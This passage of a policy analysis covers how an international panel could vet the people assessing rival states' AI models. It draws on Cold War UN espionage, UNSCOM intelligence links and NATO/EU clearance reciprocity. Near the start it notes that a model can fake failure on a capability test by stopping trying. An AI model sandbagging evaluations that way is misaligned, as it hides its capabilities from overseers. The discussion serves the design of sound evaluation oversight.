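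The panel can reduce that uncertainty with cases whose correct result is known, like the plutonium samples that were meant to pass or fail. Zero Energy distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6.2 Astra. If a new test cannot do the same, the panel should not trust its result for a third model. Langner and colleagues describe another tool, an electronic device that imitates a detector's signals so that inspectors can test the equipment without the host's samples. AI assessors could similarly run a scripted attack on the network to check whether the scoring system records it correctly.

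The three readers could also choose, after the test, which records to open. If someone has altered three of twelve records, a random choice of four has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them, and a choice of six has about a 91% chance. Opening only some of the records gives secrets limited protection, though, because a single record of a successful attack may contain the whole method.

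How much the assessors need to see depends on the result. Success is hard to fake if the model has to bring back a code word from a network whose design B's nationals have approved, but failure is much easier to fake because the model can stop trying. The readers would need to see the failed attempts and the methods the testers used to draw out the model's best performance before finding that A's model lacks the capability. They should also be able to try their own methods. Records of failed attacks are usually less dangerous than records of successful ones, so A has less reason to withhold them. If A still refuses, the panel can report that the model did not succeed in this test without concluding that it lacks the capability.

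## What international staff have leaked, and to whom

Even under the access plan above, some assessors would see material worth stealing, and vetting has to identify anyone who might pass it on. Five routes are worth separating, because investigators would look for different signs of each:

- **Placement:** a state puts its own agent into the job.
- **Recruitment in post:** an intelligence service wins over an official who already works there.
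- **Use by a powerful member:** a state exploits the organisation's equipment or access for its own intelligence work.
- **Conscience:** an official discloses something because they think outsiders should know it.
- **Coercion:** a government threatens an official or the official's family.

In most documented cases, the information went to a government, usually the official's own. This is a problem for vetting because the home state holds most of the records an investigator would want.

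### Soviet staff in the UN system

The Soviet Union is the largest known case of a state placing intelligence officers among international staff. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) lists 773 Soviet citizens working in the UN system in 1984, including 469 at the UN itself and 69 at the IAEA. It estimates that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were officers of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence and security service, or the GRU, its military counterpart. The other Soviet staff had to help the KGB when asked.

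The Soviet government chose which of its citizens to put forward for these UN jobs. The Foreign Ministry collected nominations, the KGB investigated the candidates, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them. Moscow then seconded them to the UN. When a candidate was a KGB officer, the KGB invented a career history for the forms. The UN's information office in Moscow, which the KGB also staffed, did the paperwork.

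Each Soviet employee of the UN handed their whole salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission. The clerk paid back the normal salary for a mission employee of the same rank, plus 10%. The practice began in the early 1960s, after the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates at international organisations earned three times his pay and were buying Western cars. By the 1980s it brought Moscow about $20 million a year. The staff also had to report every contact with a foreigner, and each year they assessed in writing how useful their UN post was to the Soviet operation.

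According to the Senate report, the KGB could read some of the UN's coded cables and sent some copies to Moscow. Soviet staff gave their delegation internal budget figures and advance copies of speeches, and shipped boxes of photocopied technical literature home. The KGB also wanted personnel files because they recorded staff members' debts, marriage problems and grievances. A body that vetted its own AI assessors would compile much fuller files of the same kind, and would have to guard them as closely as the evidence.

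The report describes milder conduct at the IAEA, where Soviet staff used posts in libraries and research offices to get access to Western equipment, publications and software. It does not describe any Soviet inspector passing on another state's nuclear secrets, which would be the closest parallel to a leak by an AI assessor.

Many of the intelligence officers probably wanted a UN job mainly as cover. UN staff could travel around the United States without the restrictions that applied to Soviet diplomats, and their UN papers did not show their nationality. One GRU officer toured American research institutes posing as a German who worked on the law of the sea. The one-quarter estimate therefore measures how many spies held UN jobs, and is weak evidence of how many UN secrets they took.

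### Checking the American account

US intelligence agencies wrote the report for the Senate committee. They knew a great deal about the KGB, but they were its opponents, and in the report they call for systematic Western opposition to Soviet efforts at the UN. They do not explain how they reached the figure of a quarter. In February 1985, three months before the report appeared, Newell cited a different American estimate in the Boston Globe, that a third of the more than 400 Soviets on the UN payroll worked for the KGB. Of the 469 Soviets at the UN itself, a quarter would be about 117 people and a third about 156.

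The best-known witness for the American account is Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN from 1973 until he defected in 1978. *Spying at the U.N* (Sciolino, 1985) reports that in his memoir he described attending morning briefings at the Soviet mission and receiving explicit instructions on how to do his UN job. He wrote that every candidate promised to use the post for Soviet interests before Moscow nominated them. Each of them therefore committed perjury when they took the UN's oath of independence.

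Shevchenko was in a position to know, but he was not independent of the agencies that wrote the Senate report. He said he had spied for the CIA for more than two years before he defected. American analysts had probably questioned him at length, so his memoir and the report may agree partly because he was the source for both.

UN officials angrily denied to Newell that their headquarters was a centre of intrigue, but senior officials admitted that they routinely kept Soviet colleagues out of important discussions. Some who had known Shevchenko told Sciolino that the loyalty of Soviet-bloc staff to their governments was an open secret. Brian Urquhart, a British under-secretary-general with 39 years at the UN, replied that the idea of an international civil service was still good and worked surprisingly well.

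One Scandinavian ambassador told Newell that the UN was so transparent that he saw little value in its secrets. An AI panel's secrets would be valuable if its files contained a working attack. But the panel could not exclude B's nationals, because B would then have no reason to accept the finding.

The evidence tested in court is narrower. In 1977 an American naval officer, working secretly for the FBI and naval investigators, gave an officer of a Soviet cruise ship a note offering secrets. The American's buyers included two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev. The FBI's *A Byte Out of History* (2006) describes the trap it set for them in New Jersey in May 1978, using real classified documents as bait. The two men had helped to pay the American $16,000, according to DHRA's *Navy 1978*, a US defence department list of espionage cases. They were the first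 Soviet officials to stand trial for espionage in the United States. The court sentenced them to 50 years in prison, and Washington later exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents.

The case proves that Soviet intelligence used UN jobs as cover, though the secrets came from the US Navy, not the UN. It also shows that the UN would have needed little detective work. In *United States v. Enger* (1978), Judge Lacey quotes letters in which the Soviet ambassador claimed immunity for both men, writing that each held the diplomatic rank of second secretary and that the UN Secretariat had known this all along. The UN would have learned less from searching their bank accounts than from their official status. Chernyayev himself worked in the UN's personnel office.

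If B ran its staff as Moscow did, A could not solve the problem of leaks by vetting individuals. The base rate is the share of a group who are disloyal or under a state's direction before any screening. If the base rate were a quarter and three of B's nationals were drawn at random, the chance of at least one being an intelligence officer would be 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. But B would not choose at random, and any who were not intelligence officers would still have to answer its questions when they got home.

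### Secondment and the Yakimetz case

A government that lends an official can influence them without threatening them, because it has a say in whether the job continues. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, joined the UN on secondment in 1977 and later moved to its programme planning office. On 8 February 1983, his superior told him of plans to request an extension of his contract, which ran until December. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from his Soviet government posts the day after. The UN did not renew his contract. A senior aide to the Secretary-General told The New York Times that an extension needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused", according to a summary by the United Nations (1987).

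Yakimetz lost before the UN's administrative tribunal, and the case went to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. In 1987 the Court found unanimously that the tribunal had addressed whether the law barred the UN from employing him. The tribunal had implied that it did not. Renewing the secondment would have required Moscow's consent, but the Secretary-General could choose whether to offer Yakimetz a new career appointment. The Court also found, by 11 votes to 3, that the tribunal had made no error about the UN Charter.

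The dissenters thought the Secretary-General had never really considered Yakimetz. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* argues that the Court had not produced "one scrap of evidence" of any such consideration. Schwebel pointed out that the Secretary-General had barred Yakimetz from UN premises soon after the asylum request and kept the ban until Yakimetz's job ended.

The opinion establishes that a seconded official who broke with his home state had no right to stay, even with his superior's support. An AI assessor on the same terms would know that a finding their government disliked could end their job. The opinion does not cover espionage, so it cannot confirm the Senate report's figures, and it did not decide whether Moscow had put pressure on the Secretary-General.

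Many countries outside the Soviet bloc also seconded staff to the UN, so secondment is a poor sign that an individual is a spy. More than 70 countries had civil servants on loan to the UN in 1984, according to Sciolino. West Germany and Japan topped up their nationals' UN salaries, although staff rules prohibited outside pay, and the United States made up any losses when its officials returned to government. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the departing American ambassador, objected that the Soviet Union filled its posts exclusively with government employees. A panel could avoid this kind of government influence by requiring assessors to resign from government before joining, though the promise of a job afterwards would restore much of it.

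### A false identity at the International Criminal Court

A state can also place an agent who appears to have no connection to it. In June 2022 the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, announced that it had stopped a GRU officer from taking up an internship at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which was then investigating alleged war crimes in Ukraine. The officer, Sergey Cherkasov, had lived for years as a Brazilian called Viktor Muller Ferreira and had a genuine degree from Johns Hopkins University. The Dutch authorities sent him back to Brazil, where a court convicted him of using false documents.

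On an AI panel, Cherkasov could have applied for one of the six seats meant for people from other states. His claimed Brazilian nationality would have reassured both rivals, and checks on his recent studies would have found real teachers and real marks. To expose him, investigators would have had to look for classmates, neighbours and relatives from his supposed childhood in Brazil. An international body could hardly do that without the Brazilian government's help. The ICC had already offered him the internship when the host country's intelligence service caught him.

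### Officials recruited after they arrive

Shevchenko is the clearest case of a staff member recruited while in the job. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, had to approve his nomination, and a KGB security officer watched the Soviet staff in New York, but he still passed information to the CIA. Vetting before his appointment could not have detected the relationship, because it began after he took the job.

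International work also gives recruiters easy access to people, because meeting foreigners is part of a diplomat's job. According to the Senate report, long contact between Soviet officers and African or Asian diplomats attracted less suspicion in New York, Geneva or Vienna than it would have in the diplomats' own capitals.

Governments also approach their own nationals in these settings. In October 2025 the Belgian newspaper De Tijd and several partners reported that Hungarian intelligence had run a network inside European Union institutions. Their sources included insiders from the Hungarian service and EU officials who had dealt with its officers, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán’s Secret Brussels Spy Network* (2025), published by one of the partners, the Hungarian investigative centre Direkt36, describes a Hungarian employee of the European Commission.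 A charming diplomat from Hungary's mission invited the employee to meet about twice a year, and at first the employee suspected nothing.

The Commission opened an inquiry, and its internal report, dated April 2026, leaked in July. The report confirms that Hungary posted intelligence officers to its diplomatic mission in Brussels between 2013 and 2016. The officers sought internal information, mainly from Hungarian nationals working in EU institutions, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU investigation confirms spy network at Hungarian diplomatic mission in Brussels* (2026). Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026) reports that they were discreet at first but became much more overt from 2015, and that Hungarian officials in Brussels learned about them. Euronews' *Commissioner Várhelyi faces criticism after spy ring confirmation* (2026) gives a longer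 period for the network, from 2012 to 2018.

The inquiry found no evidence of a serious security breach and named nobody as responsible, according to Jutarnji list's *Ekskluziva POLITICA* (2026). The leak nevertheless revived calls for the resignation of Olivér Várhelyi, a European commissioner who had been Hungary's EU ambassador during part of the operation. The case proves that there was a campaign of approaches, but not that valuable secrets got out. The inquiry began about a decade after the events, so it may also have struggled to establish what people said in conversation.

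A background check on the Commission employee before the first invitation would have found nothing wrong. A rule that staff must report repeated contacts with diplomats might have worked better, especially if a security officer had compared the reports and noticed the same diplomat approaching several Hungarians. A new clearance from Budapest would have been useless because the Hungarian state was doing the recruiting.

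### UNSCOM and its successor

The most powerful supporter of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) exploited its access in Iraq. The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments had seconded and continued to pay, and it also depended on governments for equipment and intelligence.

Iraq kept hiding evidence before inspectors arrived. UN officials suspected Iraqi officials assigned to the UN of passing on the inspectors' movements, according to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum. The inspectors responded by listening to the radios of the Iraqi security units they believed were moving the evidence. Officials told TIME that Israel supplied scanners, which inspectors at first carried around the country in backpacks.

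At UNSCOM's request, the United States then installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages. American officials gave the parts about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. The Iraqi units being monitored also guarded Saddam Hussein. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that the material helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed the interceptions and argued that UN resolutions called for intelligence support.

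A second, more damaging operation came to light in March 1999, when The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation had nothing to do with finding banned weapons and that UNSCOM did not know about it. Butler, Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Butler's predecessor all denied knowing about it. The account rests on unnamed American officials, and the White House never directly confirmed it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a spokesman said only that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM.

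The inspections had already ended when the revelations appeared. Iraq had banned them in August 1998, five months before the first of these reports, and the inspectors had left the country shortly before the December strikes. But the revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for its abolition, and even a UN panel with 14 of its 20 members from UNSCOM or the IAEA recommended that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible.

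In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its organisational plan, published the following April (United Nations, 2000), made most of its staff UN employees under Article 100. Extra specialists would come from a roster of people UNMOVIC had trained, and would work on UN contracts. UNMOVIC could use government-paid experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. Staff would learn the sites and timing of inspections only if they needed to. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return.

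The new rules also weakened the link between inspectors and their home states. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that he knew of seven British nationals working full-time for UNMOVIC, but that the commission had no obligation to tell London whom it hired, according to UK Parliament's *United Nations Monitoring Verification*. The change also had a drawback, because about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the Arms Control Association reported worries that the new inspectors would be worse at spotting inconsistencies in Iraq's declarations.

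Article 100 alone cannot explain any improvement, because the Soviet staff in New York had worked under it too. UNMOVIC probably gained more from paying its inspectors itself and hiring them without asking their governments. Neither reform would necessarily have exposed the hidden antennas. The technicians appeared loyal to the United States, so they could have passed the strictest American vetting. To find the antennas, UNSCOM would have needed independent engineers to take the equipment apart.

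An AI panel would face a similar danger if A's developer supplied the computers for the test. A hidden connection could let A watch how B's experts tried to draw out the model's abilities, or see which records the readers opened. However carefully the panel has vetted its assessors, someone who works for neither rival should inspect the machines.

### Disclosure for reasons of conscience

The public learned about some of UNSCOM's ties to intelligence agencies from one of its inspectors, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine major who had persuaded Israel to provide the scanners. After leaving UNSCOM, he said that the CIA had worked closely with it from as early as 1992 and that the United States had put spies on inspection teams. He expanded on these accusations in a book, according to IPS's *POLITICS-UN* (1999).

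Ritter may not have acted from conscience alone, since he had a book to sell and had quarrelled with his government over Iraq. Whatever his motives, he made his allegations to the public, not to a rival intelligence service, and the US government had already confirmed part of the story. A check for debts or secret foreign loyalties would not have predicted his disclosure. Screening out people who object strongly to misconduct would also remove assessors a panel needs, since they are the most likely to resist pressure to change a finding.

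American officials accused Annan's aides of leaking too, and the first newspaper reports in January 1999 did rely on sources in his office. At the OPCW, internal documents about an investigation in Douma, Syria, later became public during a dispute over the investigation's findings.

An assessor who believed that the panel was hiding a dangerous result would have a serious reason to go public. The panel could make a leak less likely by letting any assessor publish a dissent from the finding. A dissent such as "I believe the model can do this" would give a warning without supplying the attack method, although it might still disclose a fact that A wanted to keep secret.

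### Coercion through family or detention

Coercion is hard to document because an official who gives in to a threat has every reason to stay silent. There is much better public evidence of governments detaining international staff than of officials giving up secrets to protect themselves or their families. Besides the arrests he complained of in the late 1980s, the Secretary-General objected to exit taxes and work-permit fees that some governments imposed on their nationals at the UN. According to the United Nations study of Article 100, he sought agreement that the UN could see a detained official within 24 hours and receive a formal explanation within 48 hours.

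In 1987 the heads of UN agencies went further and agreed that the Secretary-General would ask agencies to suspend all but humanitarian work in a country if its government had clearly violated an official's immunity and the employer could not meet its obligations to that person. These measures show that the UN took detention seriously, but not that any government detained an official to obtain confidential documents.

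The Soviet staff in New York faced a quieter pressure. Newell reported that they lived in a Soviet housing compound and travelled to the UN in chartered buses. The Soviet mission controlled their pay, and KGB officers reported on their loyalty. Even if nobody mentioned prison, anyone who refused a KGB request risked losing their career and home.

Vetting can easily find out whether an assessor has parents, children or property in B. But almost all of B's nationals would, so the check wouldn't show which of them B had threatened. It would also flag some of the six outsiders, such as a scientist whose brother runs a business in B. The panel could still use the answers to protect people, by helping close relatives to move, advising an assessor against travelling home while the evidence is fresh, and giving assessors someone to call if an official visits their parents.

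### What the record leaves out

These cases include only leaks and spies that were discovered and made public. In *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987), the US State Department counted 19 Soviet officials whom six countries had expelled for espionage and related activities in 1986, down from 57 in 1985. It warned that the true totals were higher because many governments preferred not to publicise expulsions. The fall could therefore reflect less spying, less detection or less publicity about expulsions.

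The actual number of leakers could be much higher than the known number. If an organisation knows of one leaker and normally catches half of them, its best guess is that there were two, but if it normally catches one in ten, its best guess is ten. No source gives a detection rate for international staff, so the 1% chance of a leak in the earlier illustration remains an assumption that past cases cannot confirm.

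The cases are also a biased sample. Much of the evidence about the Cold War UN comes from American agencies and from defectors to the West, who had little reason to name Western agents in the Secretariat. Shevchenko's work for the CIA became public because he defected and wrote a book. An agent who retired quietly would look the same in the record as an honest official. If A's government based the panel's threat model on its own files, the model would probably describe B's methods in detail and barely mention A's.

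## Accepting another state's clearance

Under clearance reciprocity, one state or body accepts another state's clearance without repeating the investigation. NATO's 32 members share secrets this way, with each government vetting its own citizens. Reciprocity saves a great deal of work and leaves vetting to the investigators who can most easily search a candidate's police and employment records. If A and B could agree to it, the twelve-person panel might start work as soon as each assessor's home state had sent a certificate.

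### How NATO clears its staff

NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) binds every member. If a Danish analyst were to take a job at NATO headquarters, the procedure would run like this:

1. **NATO names the post.** Managers decide whether the job needs a clearance and at what level. The levels that require one are NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET and, at the top, COSMIC TOP SECRET. The lowest level, NATO RESTRICTED, requires only a briefing and need-to-know.
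2. **Denmark investigates.** Its national security authority, the office in charge of protecting classified information, checks the analyst's identity and nationality and searches security and criminal records. For COSMIC TOP SECRET it also looks into finances, education, jobs and military service, and interviews people who know the analyst.
3. **Denmark decides.** It weighs 14 criteria, which range from past espionage to drug use and unexplained wealth.
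4. **Denmark sends a certificate.** This goes from one authority to the other, and the analyst may carry it by hand only in exceptional circumstances.
5. **NATO gives access.** It briefs the analyst, who acknowledges in writing the duty to protect what they read.
6. **NATO reports any later concerns to Denmark.** Denmark alone decides whether the analyst keeps the clearance. If it withdraws the clearance, NATO must cut off access.

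For CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET, the investigation must cover at least the past 5 years, and the clearance lasts up to 10 years. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, it must cover at least the past 10 years, or 7 if the investigators conduct interviews, and the clearance lasts up to 7 years. Investigators don't have to cover the years before a candidate turned 18.

The certificate gives the analyst's name, date and place of birth, nationality, clearance level and expiry date, and the government that granted the clearance. It has a space for remarks but no section for what the investigators found, so NATO learns that Denmark granted the clearance but not why. Under the directive, Denmark may clear someone with debts or a vulnerable relative if nobody doubts their loyalty, and that person's certificate could look the same as anyone else's.

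Denmark decides whether to renew the clearance, but other governments can contribute. NATO sends Denmark the analyst's security record. At Denmark's request, Belgium, which hosts the headquarters, searches its own files, and so does any other member state where the analyst has lived. These searches matter because Denmark will have few recent records of an official who has spent 14 years in Brussels.

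The rules also allow exceptions, such as letting an interpreter from outside NATO see specific items, even at COSMIC TOP SECRET, without an appropriate clearance if the work requires a native speaker of a particular language. A panel drawn from A, B and six other states would probably need interpreters too, and an interpreter who translated an attack record for the assessors would learn as much from it as they did.

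### The EU and the European Space Agency

The EU and the European Space Agency (ESA) use nearly the same system, but each makes its own decision after the home state has made one. *Council Decision of 23 September 2013 on the security rules* (Council of the European Union, 2013) sets out the rules for staff of the EU's Council, where member governments meet, and *Security Regulations* (European Space Agency, 2020) sets out ESA's.

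| | NATO | EU Council | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates a member state's national | Home state | Home state | Home state |
| Minimum years covered, secret and top secret | 5 and 10 (7 with interviews) | 5 and 10 (7 with interviews) | 5 and 10 (7 with interviews) |
| Maximum years before renewal, secret and top secret | 10 and 7 | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| Who decides after adverse information | Home state | Home state, but the Council's staff can suspend access themselves | Home state, but ESA can withdraw its own authorisation |

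At the EU Council, the secretariat may authorise an official's access once the home state gives an assurance that it knows of nothing adverse. If the home state does not, the official can ask for a hearing and the secretariat can ask for an explanation, but the secretariat cannot overrule a refusal that the home state confirms. It can therefore be stricter than the home state but not more lenient. These rules may soon change. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025), its security committee has endorsed a revised text, which the Council has withheld from the public.

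For employees from outside its membership, ESA sends the clearance request to the member state where the employee works, if that state's law allows it to investigate foreigners. That state would have to ask the employee's country of residence for help with anything that happened there.

### What allies have in common

Reciprocity depends on agreed criteria, a shared view of who the adversary is, and a state that is able and willing to punish a leaker.

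A and B could agree on many of NATO's 14 criteria. Both would worry about an assessor who drank heavily, hid debts or had broken security rules before. Neither wants a working attack method to reach criminals or a third government, so B's clearance of one of its nationals would be some evidence that the person wouldn't sell such a method.

Governments A and B would disagree about loyalty. NATO's investigators ask whether a candidate has associated with foreign intelligence services that may threaten the alliance or its members. B's investigators would ask the same about threats to B, so they would pass a scientist who regularly briefed B's own intelligence service. They might fail a scientist who had refused to brief it, judging the refusal disloyal, although A would want that scientist on the panel.

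NATO's Cold War rules in *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1980) list 17 "countries with special security risks", including the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and, as separate entries, East Germany and East Berlin. Investigators were to look especially closely at anyone with direct or indirect connections to nationals of those countries. NATO staff needed permission to travel there, and their superiors were to urge them to report any contact they had with such nationals outside their normal duties. Earlier rules had referred to "Communist countries". According to the NATO note that proposed the change, some members had asked for it, and the new term would also let NATO add other countries to the list.

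Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania were on the list in 1980. They now belong to NATO, and the other members accept their clearances. An adversary can therefore become a state whose vetting is trusted, but these five did so after their governments had changed sides. A and B would each be at the top of the other's list. Under the 1980 rules, an assessor from A who had dinner with a colleague from B would have had to report the contact.

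Allies also sometimes disagree about who the adversary is. While Hungary was running its intelligence network in Brussels, rules like the EU Council's would have required a security office that suspected a Hungarian employee to notify Hungary's own security authority.

Punishment depends on national law as well. NATO warns staff in its briefings about the penalties in their own countries. European Space Agency regulations require member states to waive their representatives' legal immunity in cases about leaked secrets, and require the agency's governing council to waive it for others where immunity would obstruct justice. But B would have no reason to prosecute an assessor who gave A's evidence to B itself, though it could certainly prosecute one who sold the evidence to a criminal group.

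### NATO's test for outsiders

The directive has a separate rule for citizens of non-NATO countries who serve in a member state's armed forces or government. It does not cover NATO's own staff, but it is a useful test for the panel because it spells out what allies normally take for granted. The member state may give such a person NATO secrets, in support of a specified NATO activity, on four conditions:

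- The member state is willing to share its own secrets of a similar type and level with the person's country.
- The person has passed a clearance process at least as rigorous as the one for NATO nationals.
- The member state has enough legal control over the person to hold them accountable for mishandling secrets.
- The person gets no access to ATOMAL, NATO's category for nuclear information, or to other special categories.

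A government that applies the condition about sharing is in effect assuming that the person's country may learn whatever the person learns. B's three nationals would fail this condition if they had to read A's attack records, because A would never send those records to B's government. A's nationals would fail it too if B gave the panel secret intelligence about A's model.

B may well have vetted its nationals rigorously, but that is reassuring only if its investigators were looking for the same thing as the people who rely on them. The KGB itself investigated the Soviet Union's candidates for UN jobs, many of whom were intelligence officers.

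Legal control would depend on where the panel met. If it met in A, and the assessors had no immunity, A could arrest one of B's nationals for a leak, but only until that person went home. If it met in a neutral country, that country's courts would have some control over the assessors only while they were there.

NATO's exclusion of nuclear information would probably rule out the attack records too. The alliance does not trust its other three safeguards enough to show its most dangerous material to outsiders, even those who serve in a member's army.

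The six assessors from other states have better prospects, but they may need approval from both A and B. If the evidence includes both A's test results and B's intelligence, each rival must be willing to share such secrets with the assessor's country. If A and B would each share with 10% of 190 other countries, and their choices were independent, only about two countries would be acceptable to both. The real number could easily be zero, because rivals tend to distrust each other's friends.

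### The agreement between the EU and Russia

The EU once negotiated an agreement with Russia to accept each other's security clearances, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 17 November 2009 concerning the conclusion of the Agreement* (2009). Each side was to clear its own officials under its own laws, and the two matched their classification levels up to SECRET. On the Russian side, the Federal Security Service (FSB), a successor to the KGB, would coordinate the agreement and vouch for the protection of EU documents. If an EU secret leaked in Russia, the FSB would investigate and report the results to the EU.

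The agreement did not require either side to release anything. Each would decide case by case, according to its own security interests. This made the agreement easy to sign, but left almost all decisions about release for later.

Even so, the agreement with Russia took years to conclude. The EU authorised negotiations in November 2003, and the negotiators had a final text just before the summer of 2008. Russia's war with Georgia then delayed the signing, according to Bruxelles2's *The "secret defense" information exchange agreement with Russia finalized* (2009). The two sides signed the agreement in June 2010, and it took effect that September.

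They still had to settle the technical details before exchanging anything regularly. The Council of the European Union's *Exchange of EU classified information (EUCI) with third States and international organisations* (2014) listed those talks as "ongoing" in May 2014, and its 2019 edition listed them as "pending" in December 2019. By comparison, the EU's agreement with the United States took effect on 30 April 2007, and the two could exchange classified information from 26 July, 87 days later.

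Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 probably ended any real chance of an exchange, but it doesn't explain the lack of one in the previous three and a half years. Perhaps neither side had much it wanted to share. A and B would at least have a pressing reason to complete the arrangements. They could quickly copy most of the EU-Russia text, but that wouldn't make A any more willing to let B's nationals open the records.

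The EU's other agreements take a more promising approach by setting a different limit for each partner. EU officials visit the partner to assess its security before deciding what it may receive. According to the 2019 note, the United States, Norway and Australia could receive documents up to TOP SECRET, Iceland up to CONFIDENTIAL, and Serbia and Ukraine generally only up to RESTRICTED. The International Criminal Court, whose members come from around the world, was also limited to RESTRICTED. An AI panel with a similarly broad membership could expect the same caution.

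### Four spies whom allies trusted

Reciprocity has also failed between friendly states. A spy can get through because the home state investigated poorly, because other states relied too readily on that investigation, or because nobody noticed what the person did later.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled the Nazis to Britain in 1933. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Rudolf Peierls, who recruited Fuchs for atomic research, recalling "some difficulty about security clearance". The authorities at first told Peierls not to explain to Fuchs what the work was for. They gave way, and Britain cleared Fuchs to work on its atomic project from 1941. In 1943 he moved to the American project, the Manhattan Project. Its head, General Leslie Groves, accepted British assurances about the visiting scientists.

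By then Fuchs was a spy. He had volunteered to the Russians in 1942, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. He continued atomic research in Britain after the war until VENONA, an American programme for decoding Soviet messages, exposed him. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history article.

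All three safeguards failed. British investigators had a report of Fuchs's Communist past but gave it little weight, perhaps because Germany was the enemy and he was plainly anti-Nazi. The Americans did not check him again in 1943, when there was something to find. Later monitoring failed to expose him for years. Today's NATO rules might not have done much better in the initial vetting. In 1941, a five-year investigation would have reached back to 1936 and a seven-year one to 1934, after he had left Germany. Only the ten-year search would have covered his Communist activity there, and the German police were not going to help. NATO's criteria cover past membership of subversive organisations, however long ago, but a candidate can lie about it.

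A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO worked for Urenco, so Britain and West Germany depended on Dutch security to protect their centrifuge technology. The Dutch authorities gave Khan a limited clearance after a fairly light check, on the understanding that he would see little of importance. But in 1974 he spent more than two weeks at the Urenco plant in Almelo, translating secret German centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used what he had learned to build its uranium enrichment programme.

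The light check on Khan in 1972 was a weakness, but a thorough one might also have cleared him, because he seems to have offered Pakistan his help only after India's nuclear test in May 1974. Poor monitoring was the worse failure. His employer let him read material far above his clearance, and when officials became suspicious in 1975, he was moved to other work and remained free to leave. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him.

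NATO's present test for outsiders would have kept Khan away from the designs. The Netherlands would not have given them to Pakistan, and it could not punish him there, where he became a national hero. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly served with the summons.

Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, worked at NATO headquarters from 1977 to 1993 and passed thousands of pages of documents to East Germany. East German intelligence had recruited him as a student in 1968. West Germany's security investigation missed this before he arrived at NATO, and every other member relied on its result. West Germany did not catch him when it renewed his clearance, and neither did his colleagues in 16 years of working with him. Western services identified him only after East Germany had collapsed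 and its former intelligence officers began to talk. In 1994 a German court sentenced him to 12 years in prison and convicted his British wife, who had also worked at NATO, of helping him.

Herman Simm's case shows a different weakness, because he was in charge of other people's clearances. He headed the security department of Estonia's defence ministry, which was responsible for protecting NATO secrets in Estonia. Russian intelligence had recruited him in 1995, nine years before the country joined the alliance. Estonia arrested him in 2008, and a court sentenced him in 2009 to twelve and a half years in prison for treason. Estonia's investigation of Simm and its later monitoring had both failed. Other NATO members mistakenly relied on his department, not knowing that he worked for Russia.

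Simm had to betray his country to undermine NATO's system, and Estonia's courts could punish him for it. An official in B who certified an intelligence officer as an independent scientist would be following orders. A could not rely on B's courts to punish that official, because B would be more likely to promote the official than to prosecute.

### Why allies accept the risk

Four spies are not a representative sample of the people allies have cleared. About 4,000 people work at NATO headquarters, and many thousands more read NATO documents in national ministries and military commands. Most of them have presumably kept NATO's secrets. If every member insisted on investigating every official itself, a single appointment could require 32 investigations, and the alliance could hardly plan its defence.

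The wartime exchange with Britain also brought the United States valuable scientists. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Fuchs's British group there also included James Chadwick and Niels Bohr, both Nobel laureates, and Joseph Rotblat, who later won a Nobel Prize. If the American government had refused to accept British clearances, it would have kept Fuchs out but might also have lost the others.

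This is a good argument for reciprocity among allies, who can tolerate mistakes as long as few of their nationals are spies. If one cleared official in 1,000 were a spy, NATO headquarters would have about four, while a twelve-person panel would have only a 1.2% chance of including one. The argument is much weaker for rivals. The same certificates would be worth far less if B could order all three of its nationals to report what they had read, however well it had investigated them.

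A and B can still accept each other's clearances for less dangerous evidence, much as the EU shares RESTRICTED documents with countries it would not trust with anything higher. Under the access plan above, B's nationals see the scores and the test design but never the raw outputs. A could accept B's certificates for this level of access, because a leak to B would reveal little that A had not already agreed to show it.

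The three readers from other states do see the raw outputs. Their home states could certify them, as NATO members do, but both rivals would have to trust those certificates. A would want to know whether the home state shared intelligence with B, and B would want to know whether it depended on A's protection. Neither could learn this from a certificate that gives only a name, a clearance level and an expiry date.

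## Choosing between home-state vetting and vetting by the international body

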